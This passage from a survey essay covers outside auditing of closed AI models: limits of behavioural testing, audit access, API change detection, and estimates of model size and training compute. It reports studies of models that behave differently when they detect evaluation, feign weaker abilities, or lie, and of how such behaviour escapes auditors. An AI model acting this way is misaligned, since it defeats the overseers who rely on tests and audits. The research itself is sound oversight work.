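The absence of a test can also trigger a behaviour. A system has evaluation awareness if its behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested. This does not require anything like human suspicion, because the system may have learned to associate a typical test format with certain answers. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves what this implies for testing whether a system is aligned.

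In the proof, a test regime E is a finite procedure, such as a benchmark, that can produce only a finite set H of conversations. A hypothesis θ about the system specifies how it would behave in every possible conversation. It does so through a policy, which gives the probability of each response, given the conversation so far and any cue z about the setting. The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The evaluator sees the system's behaviour only in H.
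2. The possible policies include some that respond to the cue z.
3. Two different policies agree everywhere in H and diverge somewhere outside it.

Under these assumptions, no number of tests in the regime can distinguish the two policies. The probability of any test record is a product of the probabilities of the evaluator's moves and of the system's responses, averaged over the cues that occur in testing. The evaluator's moves follow the same rules in both cases, and the responses are the same by assumption. Both policies therefore give every record, and every score computed from the records, the same probability, which makes them observationally equivalent. Good behaviour in testing shows only that the system has one of the policies that behave well under test.

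Once the third assumption is granted, the conclusion follows almost immediately, and it would hold even for a system that ignored cues. Evaluation awareness matters because it gives a reason to expect the divergence in ordinary use, rather than in unusual cases that never arise.

Tests still rule out a lot. Suppose an evaluator initially gives a 90 percent chance that a system behaves well everywhere, 9 percent that it misbehaves everywhere and 1 percent that it misbehaves only outside tests. A long clean record rules out the second possibility. The evaluator should then be 98.9 percent confident that the system behaves well everywhere and 1.1 percent confident that it misbehaves only outside tests. The odds between these two remain 90 to 1, however long the testing continues.

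Santos-Grueiro also shows that a system's behaviour can differ between tests and real use only to the extent that the cues distinguish the two. If the best possible guess from the cues is right 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss, the probability of any response can differ between the two settings by at most about 10 percentage points. More realistic tests therefore reduce the problem, and an outsider's ordinary-looking queries from an ordinary account may be harder to recognise as tests than a famous benchmark. But 10 percentage points is 100 times a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, so even a test that is very hard to recognise could miss a serious failure.

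In one simulation, two agents failed at nearly the same rate in testing but at very different rates in use. Each agent had to cross a grid without stepping into lava. Guardrails marked the bridge in every test layout but only half the time in use. One agent always tried to avoid the lava, and the other took a risky shortcut when it saw few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first failed 0.009 percent of the time and the second 0.008 percent. In use, the first failed 0.024 percent of the time and the second 48.4 percent.

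Santos-Grueiro then trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to give one harmless label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced real use. With the original announcements, the model chose the right label every time, including on questions it had not seen in training. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcements, it chose the right label in only 15.9 percent of 2,880 cases. It gave neither label in two thirds of the 2,880 cases and almost always gave the cautious label in the rest. The switch depended more on particular wording than on any general recognition of tests. The experiment shows that a language model can be taught such a policy, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

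Two policies with the same outputs may differ in their internal activity, so someone with access to the internals could tell them apart. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that current tools can do this reliably, or that testing is useless, good behaviour is a sign of deception or benchmarks are badly designed.

Tests for dangerous abilities face a related limit. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes every agent, including the evaluator, by which inputs it cannot tell apart. If a system makes finer distinctions than its evaluator and knows what the evaluator can perceive, it can ignore the extra distinctions and answer as a weaker system would. A weaker system cannot pretend to be stronger in this way, because it has to give the same answer to inputs it cannot tell apart. Tests can therefore show that a system draws a distinction, but not that it lacks one. A regulator who concludes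 from behaviour alone that a system lacks an ability is assuming that the system cooperated. Mahran's model leaves out memory between questions, so it simplifies how deployed systems work.

### How much access an audit needs

These proofs concern worst cases. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much access to a model's internals helps in three practical audits, and whether more queries or computing power can replace it. For each audit, they trained a small neural network as the auditor on cases with known answers. They varied how many of the audited model's layers the auditor could see, how many queries it had and how many weights it contained.

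| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are the model's average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer pass off the answer to a different input as the real one? | Is the reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion weights |
| Number of queries | between 4 and 100 for each estimate | up to 1,400 for each model | between 100 and 3,000 replies from each model |
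| Auditor's weights | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | about 1,200 to 30,000 |

In the fairness audit, greater access to the model helped little, cutting the average error in the estimated gap by 0.01 to 0.03. More queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor had at least 10,000 weights, and a larger auditor network cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. With 100 queries and a large network, the auditor estimated the gap accurately from the model's predictions alone. The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an outsider who can see the outputs mainly needs enough of them to estimate those averages.

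Goyal and colleagues scored their manipulation audit by the chance that the auditor rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5, however much data or computing power it had. Adding the model's raw numerical score raised the result by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer added 0.06, and the first hidden layer added another 0.05. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model, mainly when the auditor could already see inside the model. A false "yes" looks exactly like a true one, but it is harder to find a substitute input that also matches in every layer.

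The lie audit fell in between. On average, the hidden layer closest to the output raised the score by 0.13, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Going from 100 to 3,000 replies added 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them. The auditor scored 0.90 with 3,000 replies and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 replies and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 replies and one hidden layer. Extra computing power added little. Whether more data could make up for missing layers depended on the model. It could for Mistral, the smallest of the four.

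The auditors in this experiment had learned from lies that the models told when instructed to. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 on these lies to 0.67 on other kinds, such as denying knowledge to a user who had stated a harmful purpose. On one of the other kinds, the scores for Llama and Mistral were 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. More data often lowered the scores on these other kinds of lie, and more access lowered them for some kinds, perhaps because the auditor learned to recognise the instruction to lie rather than lying itself.

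This is a failure of the transfer assumption, that a relation found in known cases also holds elsewhere. An outsider who trains a lie detector on open models and applies it to a closed one makes the same assumption. Goyal and colleagues also worked under controlled conditions, where they could label the right answers in advance. An auditor of a real company cannot always do that. Some of their charts also show the best of 64 attempts, but better audit methods than theirs may exist.

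### The dispute over black-box audits

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that no one can try every input, so auditors choose the ones that seem relevant and may miss failures that occur only on unusual ones. Auditors who can only query the system also cannot examine a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the test can correct the answers on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. An auditor with the weights can search for harmful inputs much more efficiently and can train the model further to bring out dormant abilities. Casper and colleagues suggest protecting trade secrets by letting auditors run such procedures without being able to copy the weights.

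Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors need at least black-box access. Seeing the training data, the training procedure or the design of the untrained model does not settle how the finished model behaves, because each is compatible with many different models. Querying the system gives evidence about how it actually behaves. It also exposes fewer secrets, and an auditor can put the same questions to systems of different design.

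The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Cen and Alur accept that the minimum is not always enough. Queries cannot reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. To decide what more an auditor needs, Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the starting presumption determines who must supply the evidence.

Suppose a rule allows at most one violation per 1,000 queries, and an auditor sends 1,000 queries and finds none. If the law presumes compliance, the system passes, since nothing contradicts the presumption. If the law presumes non-compliance, the system does not pass, because a system at the limit would produce a clean record 37 percent of the time. The company then has a reason to allow another 2,000 queries, whereas under a presumption of compliance it benefits from allowing as few queries as possible.

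The 2026 results support each side on different questions. The fairness audit supports Cen and Alur on rules about outcomes, such as the New York City law on hiring software that they discuss, which compares selection rates between groups. The manipulation audit undercuts their argument that the results of black-box audits "are guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice. The guarantee fails if the developer substitutes answers or the system responds to signs of a test. Cen and Alur did list manipulation as an open problem, and Cen also co-authored the 2026 experiments.

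Casper and colleagues make a practical complaint about finite tests, which the theorems of Santos-Grueiro and Srivastava prove under stated assumptions. The lie audit is less favourable to Casper and colleagues, because nearly all the benefit came from a single layer and even full access did not produce a detector that worked on unfamiliar lies. The access needed to test a governance model therefore depends on the quantity being estimated. An outsider can estimate the rate of a common, visible outcome from queries alone, but not the chance that a system behaves differently when nobody is testing it.

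### Changes to the system between tests

Even a sound estimate may describe a system that no longer exists, because a company can change a model, its hidden instructions or its filters without changing the product's name. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of recognising prime numbers on which the results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60 percent between their March and June 2023 versions. Neither of those GPT-3.5 versions is still available, so nobody can repeat the test on them.

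A closed system's answers can change by accident. Infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and at their peak affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A researcher comparing rule-breaking before and after a law could mistake the effect of such a fault for an effect of the law.

An outsider can test for changes statistically. One method, from Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, uses the probabilities of possible next words, which some services report. They fluctuate between identical requests, so a simple check for equality would raise constant false alarms. The test instead takes four steps:

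1. Send the same one-letter prompt several times on each of two dates, and record the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest next words.
2. Average the values for each word on each date, and calculate the mean absolute difference between the dates.
3. Pool all the responses, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the difference. Repeat this many times.
4. If random splits rarely produce a difference as large as the real one, conclude that the system has changed.

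In trials on small open models, this method detected changes as small as one step of further training. A year of hourly checks would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Hourly checks need a stricter threshold than the usual 5 percent significance level, which would produce about 440 false alarms a year.

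Only 23 percent of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, reported these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model without them. Most services let users turn down the randomness in how the system picks its next word. At the lowest setting, it always picks the most likely word unless two words are almost exactly tied. When an input produces such a tie, even a tiny change to the model can break it.

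The method sends many random inputs three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It then repeats these inputs later and compares the answers. Such inputs were easy to find for most of the 131 services tested, usually with fewer than 1,500 requests. The method performed as well as the best tests that use probabilities, and it cost a thirtieth as much as the cheapest comparable method that reads only the answers.

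Neither test shows what changed or whether the change affects safety. A new software library, for example, may shift the probabilities slightly without changing the rate of rule-breaking. A tester who detects a change therefore knows that earlier estimates need repeating. Both tests also examine only the system that answers the tester's account, so a tester who detects no change cannot rule out that the provider sends other customers to a different model.

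### Conclusions that need open weights or training data

Downloading a model's weights fixes the version. Renting access to an open-weight model gives less assurance that the version stays the same. Michaelov and colleagues think hosting companies solve this problem, but 34 of the 37 changes that Chauvin and colleagues suspected in 2025 were in services running open-weight models. Most of the services they monitored ran such models, so this does not show that closed systems change less often.

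Michaelov and colleagues describe two obstacles besides unstable versions. Outsiders cannot separate a closed model from the hidden instructions, search tools and filters around it, and they usually see only text, without the probabilities behind it. How much these obstacles matter depends on the claim.

| Claim | Closed system | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| The system can behave in a certain way | enough | enough |
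| It does so at a certain rate | only if the version is fixed | enough |
| One underlying model does so more than another | only if the version is fixed and outsiders can separate the model from its filters | enough |
| A design feature explains the difference, judging from outputs | as above, and outsiders also need word probabilities | enough |
| A particular internal mechanism produces the behaviour | not enough | sometimes enough; may also need training data or code |

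A single recorded violation by a closed system can refute a model that predicts none, even if the provider later changes or withdraws the system. Many other governance questions concern the product as a whole. A liability law, for example, applies to the harm a product causes, whether the model or its filter failed. An outsider could therefore compare the violation rates of two closed products if their versions stayed fixed, but could not explain the difference. That explanation matters when a governance model distinguishes between kinds of safety work, as Tsoy's does between the provider's training and the firms' own.

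Answering questions about a model's training data takes more than open weights. A model may do well on a safety test because the questions were in its training data, and researchers cannot settle whether they were by examining the weights alone. To find out whether a certain kind of data caused a behaviour, they also need the data, and often copies of the model saved during training. A few models, such as Pythia and OLMo, come with both.

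## Estimating a closed model's size and training compute

A developer knows its system's parameter count and training compute, even though it may not know how the system would behave outside tests. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model may pose a systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP). Outsiders can estimate size and training compute from the chips the company uses, the prices it charges and the facts its system can recall. Each estimate requires an assumption about something else that is hidden, and that assumption usually causes most of the error.

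### Training compute from chips and time

The usual formula multiplies four quantities:

training compute = chips × time × speed × utilisation.

Time is in seconds, speed is the most operations per second that one chip could do in theory, and utilisation is the share of that speed that the training run achieves. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, gives an example on its methods page, *Estimation*. OpenAI reported training its image model ImageGPT for about 2,500 chip-days on a chip with a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Epoch assumed a utilisation of 30 percent, which gives a training compute of 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

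Suppose outsiders learn that a company trained a model on 60,000 chips for 90 days, and that each chip can do 10^15 FLOP per second. At full speed the run would take 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Real runs are slower, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives a utilisation of 15 to 35 percent for ordinary training runs. On that range the run took between 0.7 and 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. A law that applies above 10^26 FLOP would cover this model only if utilisation was above 21 percent. Denain and Wu treat their two figures as the 10th and 90th percentiles of a probability distribution, which implies a 58 percent chance that the run was above the threshold.

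Other researchers use other ranges, and the choice changes the answer.

| Source of the range | Utilisation | Training compute (10^26 FLOP) | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denain and Wu | 15–35% | 0.7–1.6 | unclear |
| Erben and colleagues | 20–60% | 0.9–2.8 | unclear |
| Epoch AI's database | 30–50% | 1.4–2.3 | yes |

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives a range for language models in general. Denain and Wu deliberately set their range low because they were studying two Chinese companies that they assumed had trained on the H800, a chip with the same peak speed as Nvidia's H100 but slower memory and connections. An outsider who knew that the 60,000 chips were H100s could reasonably use Epoch's range and conclude that the law applies. Little evidence supports any of these ranges, since Epoch AI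 has utilisation estimates for only 22 models.

The same uncertainty about utilisation does not matter for the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because the run would fall below it only if utilisation were under 2.1 percent, which no one thinks plausible. Whether an estimate is good enough therefore depends on both the method and how far the model's training compute is from the threshold.

The estimate also depends on another hidden input, the precision of the numbers used in training, because chips work faster on numbers with fewer digits. Denain and Wu give the H800 a peak speed of about 0.99 × 10^15 FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers and 1.51 × 10^15 for 8-bit numbers. If the company in the example had trained with 8-bit numbers, the higher peak speed would put the run at 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP even at 15 percent utilisation.

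The law may also count operations that an outsider cannot see from the main training run. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider that generates 100 samples of private training data with an AI system and keeps the best 10 should count the computation for all 100. The guidelines exclude safety evaluations, failed experiments and the training of a larger model whose answers the new model imitates. Erben and colleagues had recommended leaving out generated data, partly because an auditor can hardly tell which model produced it. Because the Commission does count generated data, an outsider who estimates the final run at 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP cannot say that the legal total is below 10^26 FLOP. The outsider also cannot base the estimate on all the chips a company owns, because final training runs use only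 a minority of its research computing.

The Commission accepts any method that is accurate to within 30 percent in the provider's best judgement. The outsider in the example knows the chips and the dates exactly, but the top of their range is still 2.3 times the bottom.

### Training compute from size and data

A second formula counts the operations directly. To process one token (a word or part of a word), a language model does about two operations for each weight it uses. Learning from that token takes about four more. Training compute is therefore about

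6 × weights in use × training tokens.

Erben and colleagues checked the short formula against Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 405 billion weights. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6 percent less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation.

For a closed model both inputs are secret, and an outsider who estimates the total parameter count must also know the model's design to calculate its training compute. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, which divides the weights into groups and uses only a few groups for each token. Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 397 billion weights but uses only 17 billion for each token. If it had trained on 30 trillion tokens, the formula would give 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. Using the total number of weights by mistake would give 7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is well above it.

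### Training compute from test scores

When outsiders know neither the chips nor the design, Epoch works backwards from benchmark scores in four steps:

1. Collect scores on many benchmarks for models whose training compute is public.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve that links training compute to score.
3. Read off the training compute at which each curve reaches the closed model's score.
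4. Combine the results, and check the method by hiding some known scores and seeing whether the curves still predict well.

The curves assume that the closed model turns computation into ability about as efficiently as the models used in the fit. Developers keep improving that efficiency, so a curve fitted to older models would overestimate the compute of a newer one. Epoch therefore fits the curve only to models of similar efficiency. For the leading models of 2024, it used only models about as efficient as the Llama 3 family or more so.

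Epoch warns against using these estimates to study how test scores depend on training compute. The same warning applies to testing governance models. A model might predict that a cap on training compute will hold back AI's abilities. If the compute figures were calculated from those abilities, the data would confirm that prediction whether or not it was true.

Epoch labels each entry in its database with one of three confidence levels, each defined by a 90 percent interval. The true value should lie within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate, a factor of 10 of a "likely" one and a factor of 31 of a "speculative" one. The estimate for GPT-4 is speculative because it rests on second-hand reports about the chips and the length of training. For a speculative estimate of 10^26, the interval runs from about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27.

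These errors matter less when the question is how many models a law will cover. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model with an estimated training compute above 10^26. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, or between 10 and 80 under slower or faster growth. If some estimates are too high and others too low, the count may still be about right. But a mistake about utilisation would probably shift all the estimates in the same direction. Denain and Wu therefore drew one value of utilisation and applied it to every model when they simulated their uncertainty.

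A shared error cancels in a comparison. Suppose two companies use the same type of chip for 90 days, one with 60,000 chips and the other with 30,000. If their utilisation is the same, the first uses twice as much compute. If it differs, the smaller cluster could use more, as it would at 35 percent utilisation against 15 percent for the larger one. Given Denain and Wu's range for utilisation, an outsider can be sure which company used more compute only if their chip-days differ by a factor of more than 2.3.

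### Size from price and speed

Outsiders can also estimate a model's size from the price and speed of the company's service. A larger model needs more operations for each token, so it costs more to run and generates text more slowly on the same chips.

Suppose a company charges $2 per million tokens and spends $1 of that on computing. Denain and Wu assume that a chip with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second costs between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour, so $1 buys between 1,200 and 2,400 seconds. They put utilisation between 5 and 20 percent for a type of training that consists mostly of generating answers, which is similar to serving customers. At that utilisation, $1 buys between 60 billion and 480 billion operations for each of the million tokens. At two operations per weight, the model uses between 30 billion and 240 billion weights per token.

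The assumption that computing accounts for half the price is also a guess. If the company sold at cost, the range would be 60 billion to 480 billion weights, and if it sold below cost to win users, the range would be higher. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, puts the error of estimates based on price and speed at a factor of two or more. Outsiders have to guess which chips the company uses, how many requests it processes together and how much it compresses the weights.

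*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) found that a public interface could reveal the width of OpenAI's models, an architectural dimension that tends to rise with parameter count. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make width harder to extract.

### Size from what a model knows

Li's own method estimates a model's size from the number of facts it has stored. A model can work out the answer to an arithmetic problem, but it can't work out the year a provincial university opened unless it has stored that year. Storing one of about 500 plausible years takes about 9 bits. Earlier research suggests that a network can store between 2 and 4 bits of factual knowledge per weight, so storing a larger number of obscure facts takes more weights.

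Li assembled 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200, from common knowledge to the very obscure. An easy question asks for the capital of Norway, and one of the hardest asks which body of water the Bolshaya Khopa, a river in northern Russia, flows into. The public database Wikidata is the source of 557 questions, and another 345 ask for a computer scientist's field and one piece of evidence, such as a paper or a co-author. Li set the difficulty using six reference models, from one with half a billion weights to Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not. The seventh tier holds questions that none of the six can answer.

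An AI system marked the answers. In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, a correct answer scored 1, an admission of ignorance 0 and a wrong answer −1. A model's overall score A was the average of its seven tier scores. Li then fitted a line to the scores of 89 open models with known sizes:

A = 0.132 + 0.147 × log10(N),

where N is the parameter count in billions. The R² was 0.917, meaning that the line accounted for about 92 percent of the variation in scores. Turning the equation round gives the size of a closed model from its score:

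N = 10^((A − 0.132)/0.147).

A score of 0.60 gives an estimate of 1.5 trillion weights, and a score of 0.70 gives 7.3 trillion. Each rise of 0.1 multiplies the estimate by about 4.8, so small changes in the scoring can greatly change the estimated size.

The largest open model in the fit, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights, and the line reaches that size at a score of 0.60. For any higher score, the formula extrapolates beyond the models of known size. Li's headline estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 9.7 trillion weights, six times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

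Because the open models ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, a factor of about 12,000, the fitted line could miss individual models by a lot despite its high R². Li's 90 percent prediction interval ran from a third of the estimate to three times it, which put GPT-5.5 between 3.2 and 29 trillion weights.

### How a scoring rule changed the answer

Two outside researchers reran Li's published code and found two problems. The first was that the code raised every negative tier score to zero, although the paper said that tier scores could be negative. Suppose a small model gets 5 percent of a hard tier right, 75 percent wrong and declines the rest. Its tier score should be −0.70, but the code makes it 0. If this happens in three of the seven tiers, the overall score is 0.3 too high.

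Small models guess wrongly more often than large ones, so the floor raised their scores most. This narrowed the gap between small and large models and flattened the line relating score to size. On a flatter line, the same difference in score corresponds to a larger difference in size. In the corrected analysis, a rise of 0.1 in score multiplied the size estimate by about 2.3 instead of 4.8.

The second problem was ambiguous questions. The two researchers removed 131, about 9 percent of the total, mostly because they used names shared by several researchers or places. Such questions were concentrated in the harder tiers, which separate the strongest models.

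After both corrections, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion weights to about 1.5 trillion. The fit was also looser, with an R² of 0.815 and a 90 percent interval of 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. For Kimi K2.5, an open model with about 1 trillion weights, the estimate fell from 3.1 trillion to 0.68 trillion. The two researchers took the drop for GPT-5.5 as a sign that the method depended too much on scoring choices, and did not offer 1.5 trillion as the model's true size.

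Li replied with estimates that varied the penalty for a wrong answer, the floor and the set of open models. The table shows the results for GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning, which the first version had estimated at 8.8 trillion. The 9.7 trillion estimate was for a higher-scoring setting.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Floor at zero | R² on all open models | GPT-5.5 (trillion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
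| none | no effect | 0.908 | 7.6 |
| 0.5 | yes | 0.920 | 8.3 |
| 0.5 | no | 0.878 | 3.1 |
| 1 (first version) | yes | 0.917 | 8.8 |
| 1 | no | 0.784 | 1.9 |

When Li fitted the line only to mixture-of-experts models, the estimate reached 10.4 trillion parameters, making the full range 1.9 to 10.4 trillion. Li had chosen the rule by how well it fitted the open models, but that fit cannot show which rule is accurate for closed ones. Rules with R² values of 0.908 and 0.878 fit models of known size almost equally well, yet their estimates for GPT-5.5 differ by a factor of 2.5. Li conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

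The revised paper drops the penalty, which also makes the floor irrelevant, and leaves out 89 questions that Li's check flagged as ambiguous. The fit on 93 open models has an R² of 0.910, and a rise of 0.1 in a model's score now multiplies the size estimate by about 4.3. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Li warns that the true uncertainty is wider for models this large, because only two of the sizes used in the fit are above 1 trillion.

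To test the revised method on known sizes, Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the rest. Half the predictions were within a factor of 1.48 of the true size, and 86 percent were within a factor of 3. Some errors were large. The method estimated about 490 billion weights for a 70-billion-weight model from Nvidia, and about 18 billion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion.

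These checks depend on the transfer assumption that closed models resemble open ones in how they learn and answer. A model that refuses to answer when it is unsure breaks that assumption, because a refusal scores the same as ignorance. The size estimates for successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, from 4.5 to 4.8, are 892 billion, 1.3 trillion, 538 billion and 236 billion weights. Li attributes the fall to more frequent refusals rather than smaller models. A company that trained its model to be more careful about facts could therefore appear to have shrunk it by three quarters or more.

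Refusals also affect how the models rank by estimated size. Without a penalty for wrong answers, GPT-4.1 is estimated at 2.2 trillion weights and Claude Opus 4.7 at 538 billion. With a penalty of 2 for each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 falls to 1.3 trillion and Opus 4.7 rises to 1.5 trillion. The revised paper presents the method as suitable for relative rankings, but when companies have different refusal policies, the ranking of their models also depends on the scoring rule.

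Some of Li's findings held up in the re-analysis. Scores still rose steadily with the logarithm of size. At a given size, newer open models did not know more obscure facts than older ones, and this was true under every variation the two researchers tried. In the revised paper, scores at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gain would have been about 1.3 points if models had improved as much in storing facts efficiently as they have in reasoning. This supports using older open models to judge the size of newer ones, at least among open models. On GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, scores rose by about 2 points a month at the same size, so reasoning tests are a much poorer guide to size.

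Li also found that, in mixture-of-experts models, knowledge correlates more closely with the total number of weights than with the number in use. The finding held up, but the advantage of using the total is modest. In the first version, the typical error was a factor of 1.49 with the total and 1.69 with the weights in use.

### Lower bounds from famous texts

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, May 2026) presents a more cautious method. It also relies on memorization, but it tests how well a model continues famous texts instead of how well it answers questions. Nearly every developer's training data contains many copies of *Hamlet*, the Bible and the United States Constitution, so a difference in how well two models reproduce them is more likely to come from size than from data.

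Nikolić gave each model fragments, 4 to 24 tokens long, from 37 such texts and counted how often it produced the right next word. The test needed no written questions or subjective grading. To check that the models had been trained on the texts about equally often, Nikolić ranked the texts by how accurately each model completed them. The models' rankings agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.91 between pairs of models. For four obscure texts, the correlation was 0.43.

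The method takes the higher of two lower bounds. For the first, Nikolić compressed each model's results into a single number and fitted a curve relating that number to model size across 19 open models. These models have between 8 and 405 billion weights and use all of them at once. When Nikolić left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, every prediction was within a factor of 2 of the true size, so the bound is half the predicted size.

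The second bound comes from comparing models in pairs. For each of 37 texts, Nikolić calculated how much more accurate one model was than the other. If neither model were really better, each difference would be equally likely to favour either one. The test flips the signs of the differences in many combinations and counts how often the total is at least as large as the real one. If that happens less than 5 percent of the time, Nikolić classifies the first model as larger. Among the 19 open models, 91 percent of these classifications were right. A closed model's bound is the size of the largest open model it beats in this test.

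Nikolić then tried the method on 16 open mixture-of-experts models. No bound exceeded the true size, although with only 16 cases the true failure rate could still be as high as 17 percent. The bounds were often far too low, at 11 to 86 percent of the true size. The bound for WizardLM-2, which has 176 billion weights, came close to failing, because the curve put the model at 302 billion and only the halving brought the bound down to 151 billion.

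Nikolić's lower bound was 433 billion weights for Claude Opus 4.6 and 111 billion for GPT-5.4. Li's revised estimates for the same models are about 1.6 trillion (with extended reasoning) and 1.1 trillion. Both estimates are above the bounds, so the two sets of figures are compatible. The two measures sometimes move in opposite directions, however. Between Claude 3.5 Haiku and Haiku 4.5, Li's score falls, which implies a smaller model, while Nikolić's bound rises from 35 to 49 billion.

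The bounds do not support Nikolić's reading of them as a sign that OpenAI has stopped making its models larger. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all have a bound of 111 billion weights, but so do four of the open mixture-of-experts models, whose true sizes run from 397 billion to 1 trillion. The rankings were reliable for models that use all their weights, but the curve put the 1-trillion-weight MiMo-V2-Pro at 198 billion, below WizardLM-2. An outsider who does not know a closed model's design therefore cannot tell whether its ranking is reliable.

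Nikolić assumes that developers do not try to hide a model's size. A developer could reduce the estimate by training its system not to reproduce famous texts. The estimate would still be a valid lower bound, so the method is safer to use in enforcement than one that can overestimate size as well as underestimate it.

### Ranking, thresholds and exact values

Governance models use size and training compute to rank companies, decide which ones a rule covers, and calculate other quantities. The estimates are accurate enough for the first two uses in some cases. The table applies to closed models.

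| Method | Which of two models is larger? | Is the model above a threshold? | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, time, speed and utilisation | yes, if known chip-days on the same chips differ by more than about 2.3 times | yes, if the whole range lies on one side | no |
| Test scores (Epoch AI) | only for large gaps and similar efficiency | only far from the line | no |
| Price and speed | only for large gaps in weights in use, with similar chips and profit margins | only far from the line | no |
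| Li | only for large gaps and similar refusal habits | not reliably above 1.6 trillion weights | no |
| Nikolić | yes, if both models use all their weights at once | can show "above" but never "below" | no |

With Li's method, a gap between two models' estimates has to be about fivefold to count as large. If each estimate can be wrong by a factor of 3.2 and the errors are independent, the ratio of two estimates can be wrong by a factor of about 5. Most of the leading closed models in Li's list have estimates closer together than that.

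A threshold is easier to apply when the law allows one-sided evidence. A regulator could use Nikolić's lower bound as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 has more than 400 billion weights, but could not use the lower bound of 111 billion to exempt GPT-5.4 from a rule that starts at 200 billion. The chip formula can show that training compute is above or below a threshold. If the company in the first example published only its utilisation, outsiders could settle whether the run itself crossed 10^26.

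None of the methods is precise enough to test a model whose predictions change direction when an input changes by a factor of two or three. In Laufer and colleagues' model, doubling the producer's cost can reverse the effect of a safety floor. If a modeller assumed that this cost rose in proportion to training compute, even an estimate that Epoch labels "confident" would be too imprecise to determine the direction of the effect.

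## Estimating a company's research inputs from public data

Many governance models need facts about the AI system and also about the company, such as how much staff time and computing power it uses for research. Outsiders have tried to estimate these amounts from job adverts, price lists and company accounts. Whitfill and Wu (2025) used such data in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* to estimate how far AI companies can replace computing power with research labour.

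Whether AI research can speed up without more computing power matters for policy on self-improving AI. If an AI system could do everything a human AI researcher does, a company could run many copies of it to find better algorithms, then use those algorithms to run still more copies on the same chips. Progress might accelerate without any new hardware, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion. The best objection, according to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, is that researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If so, a government cap on chips would also limit the acceleration, unless extra thinking can make up for missing experiments.

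### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. Here it is the percentage by which a company raises its computing power per researcher when researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to computing. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

Whitfill and Wu combine research computing K and researchers H into a single amount of research effort,

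F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)H^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

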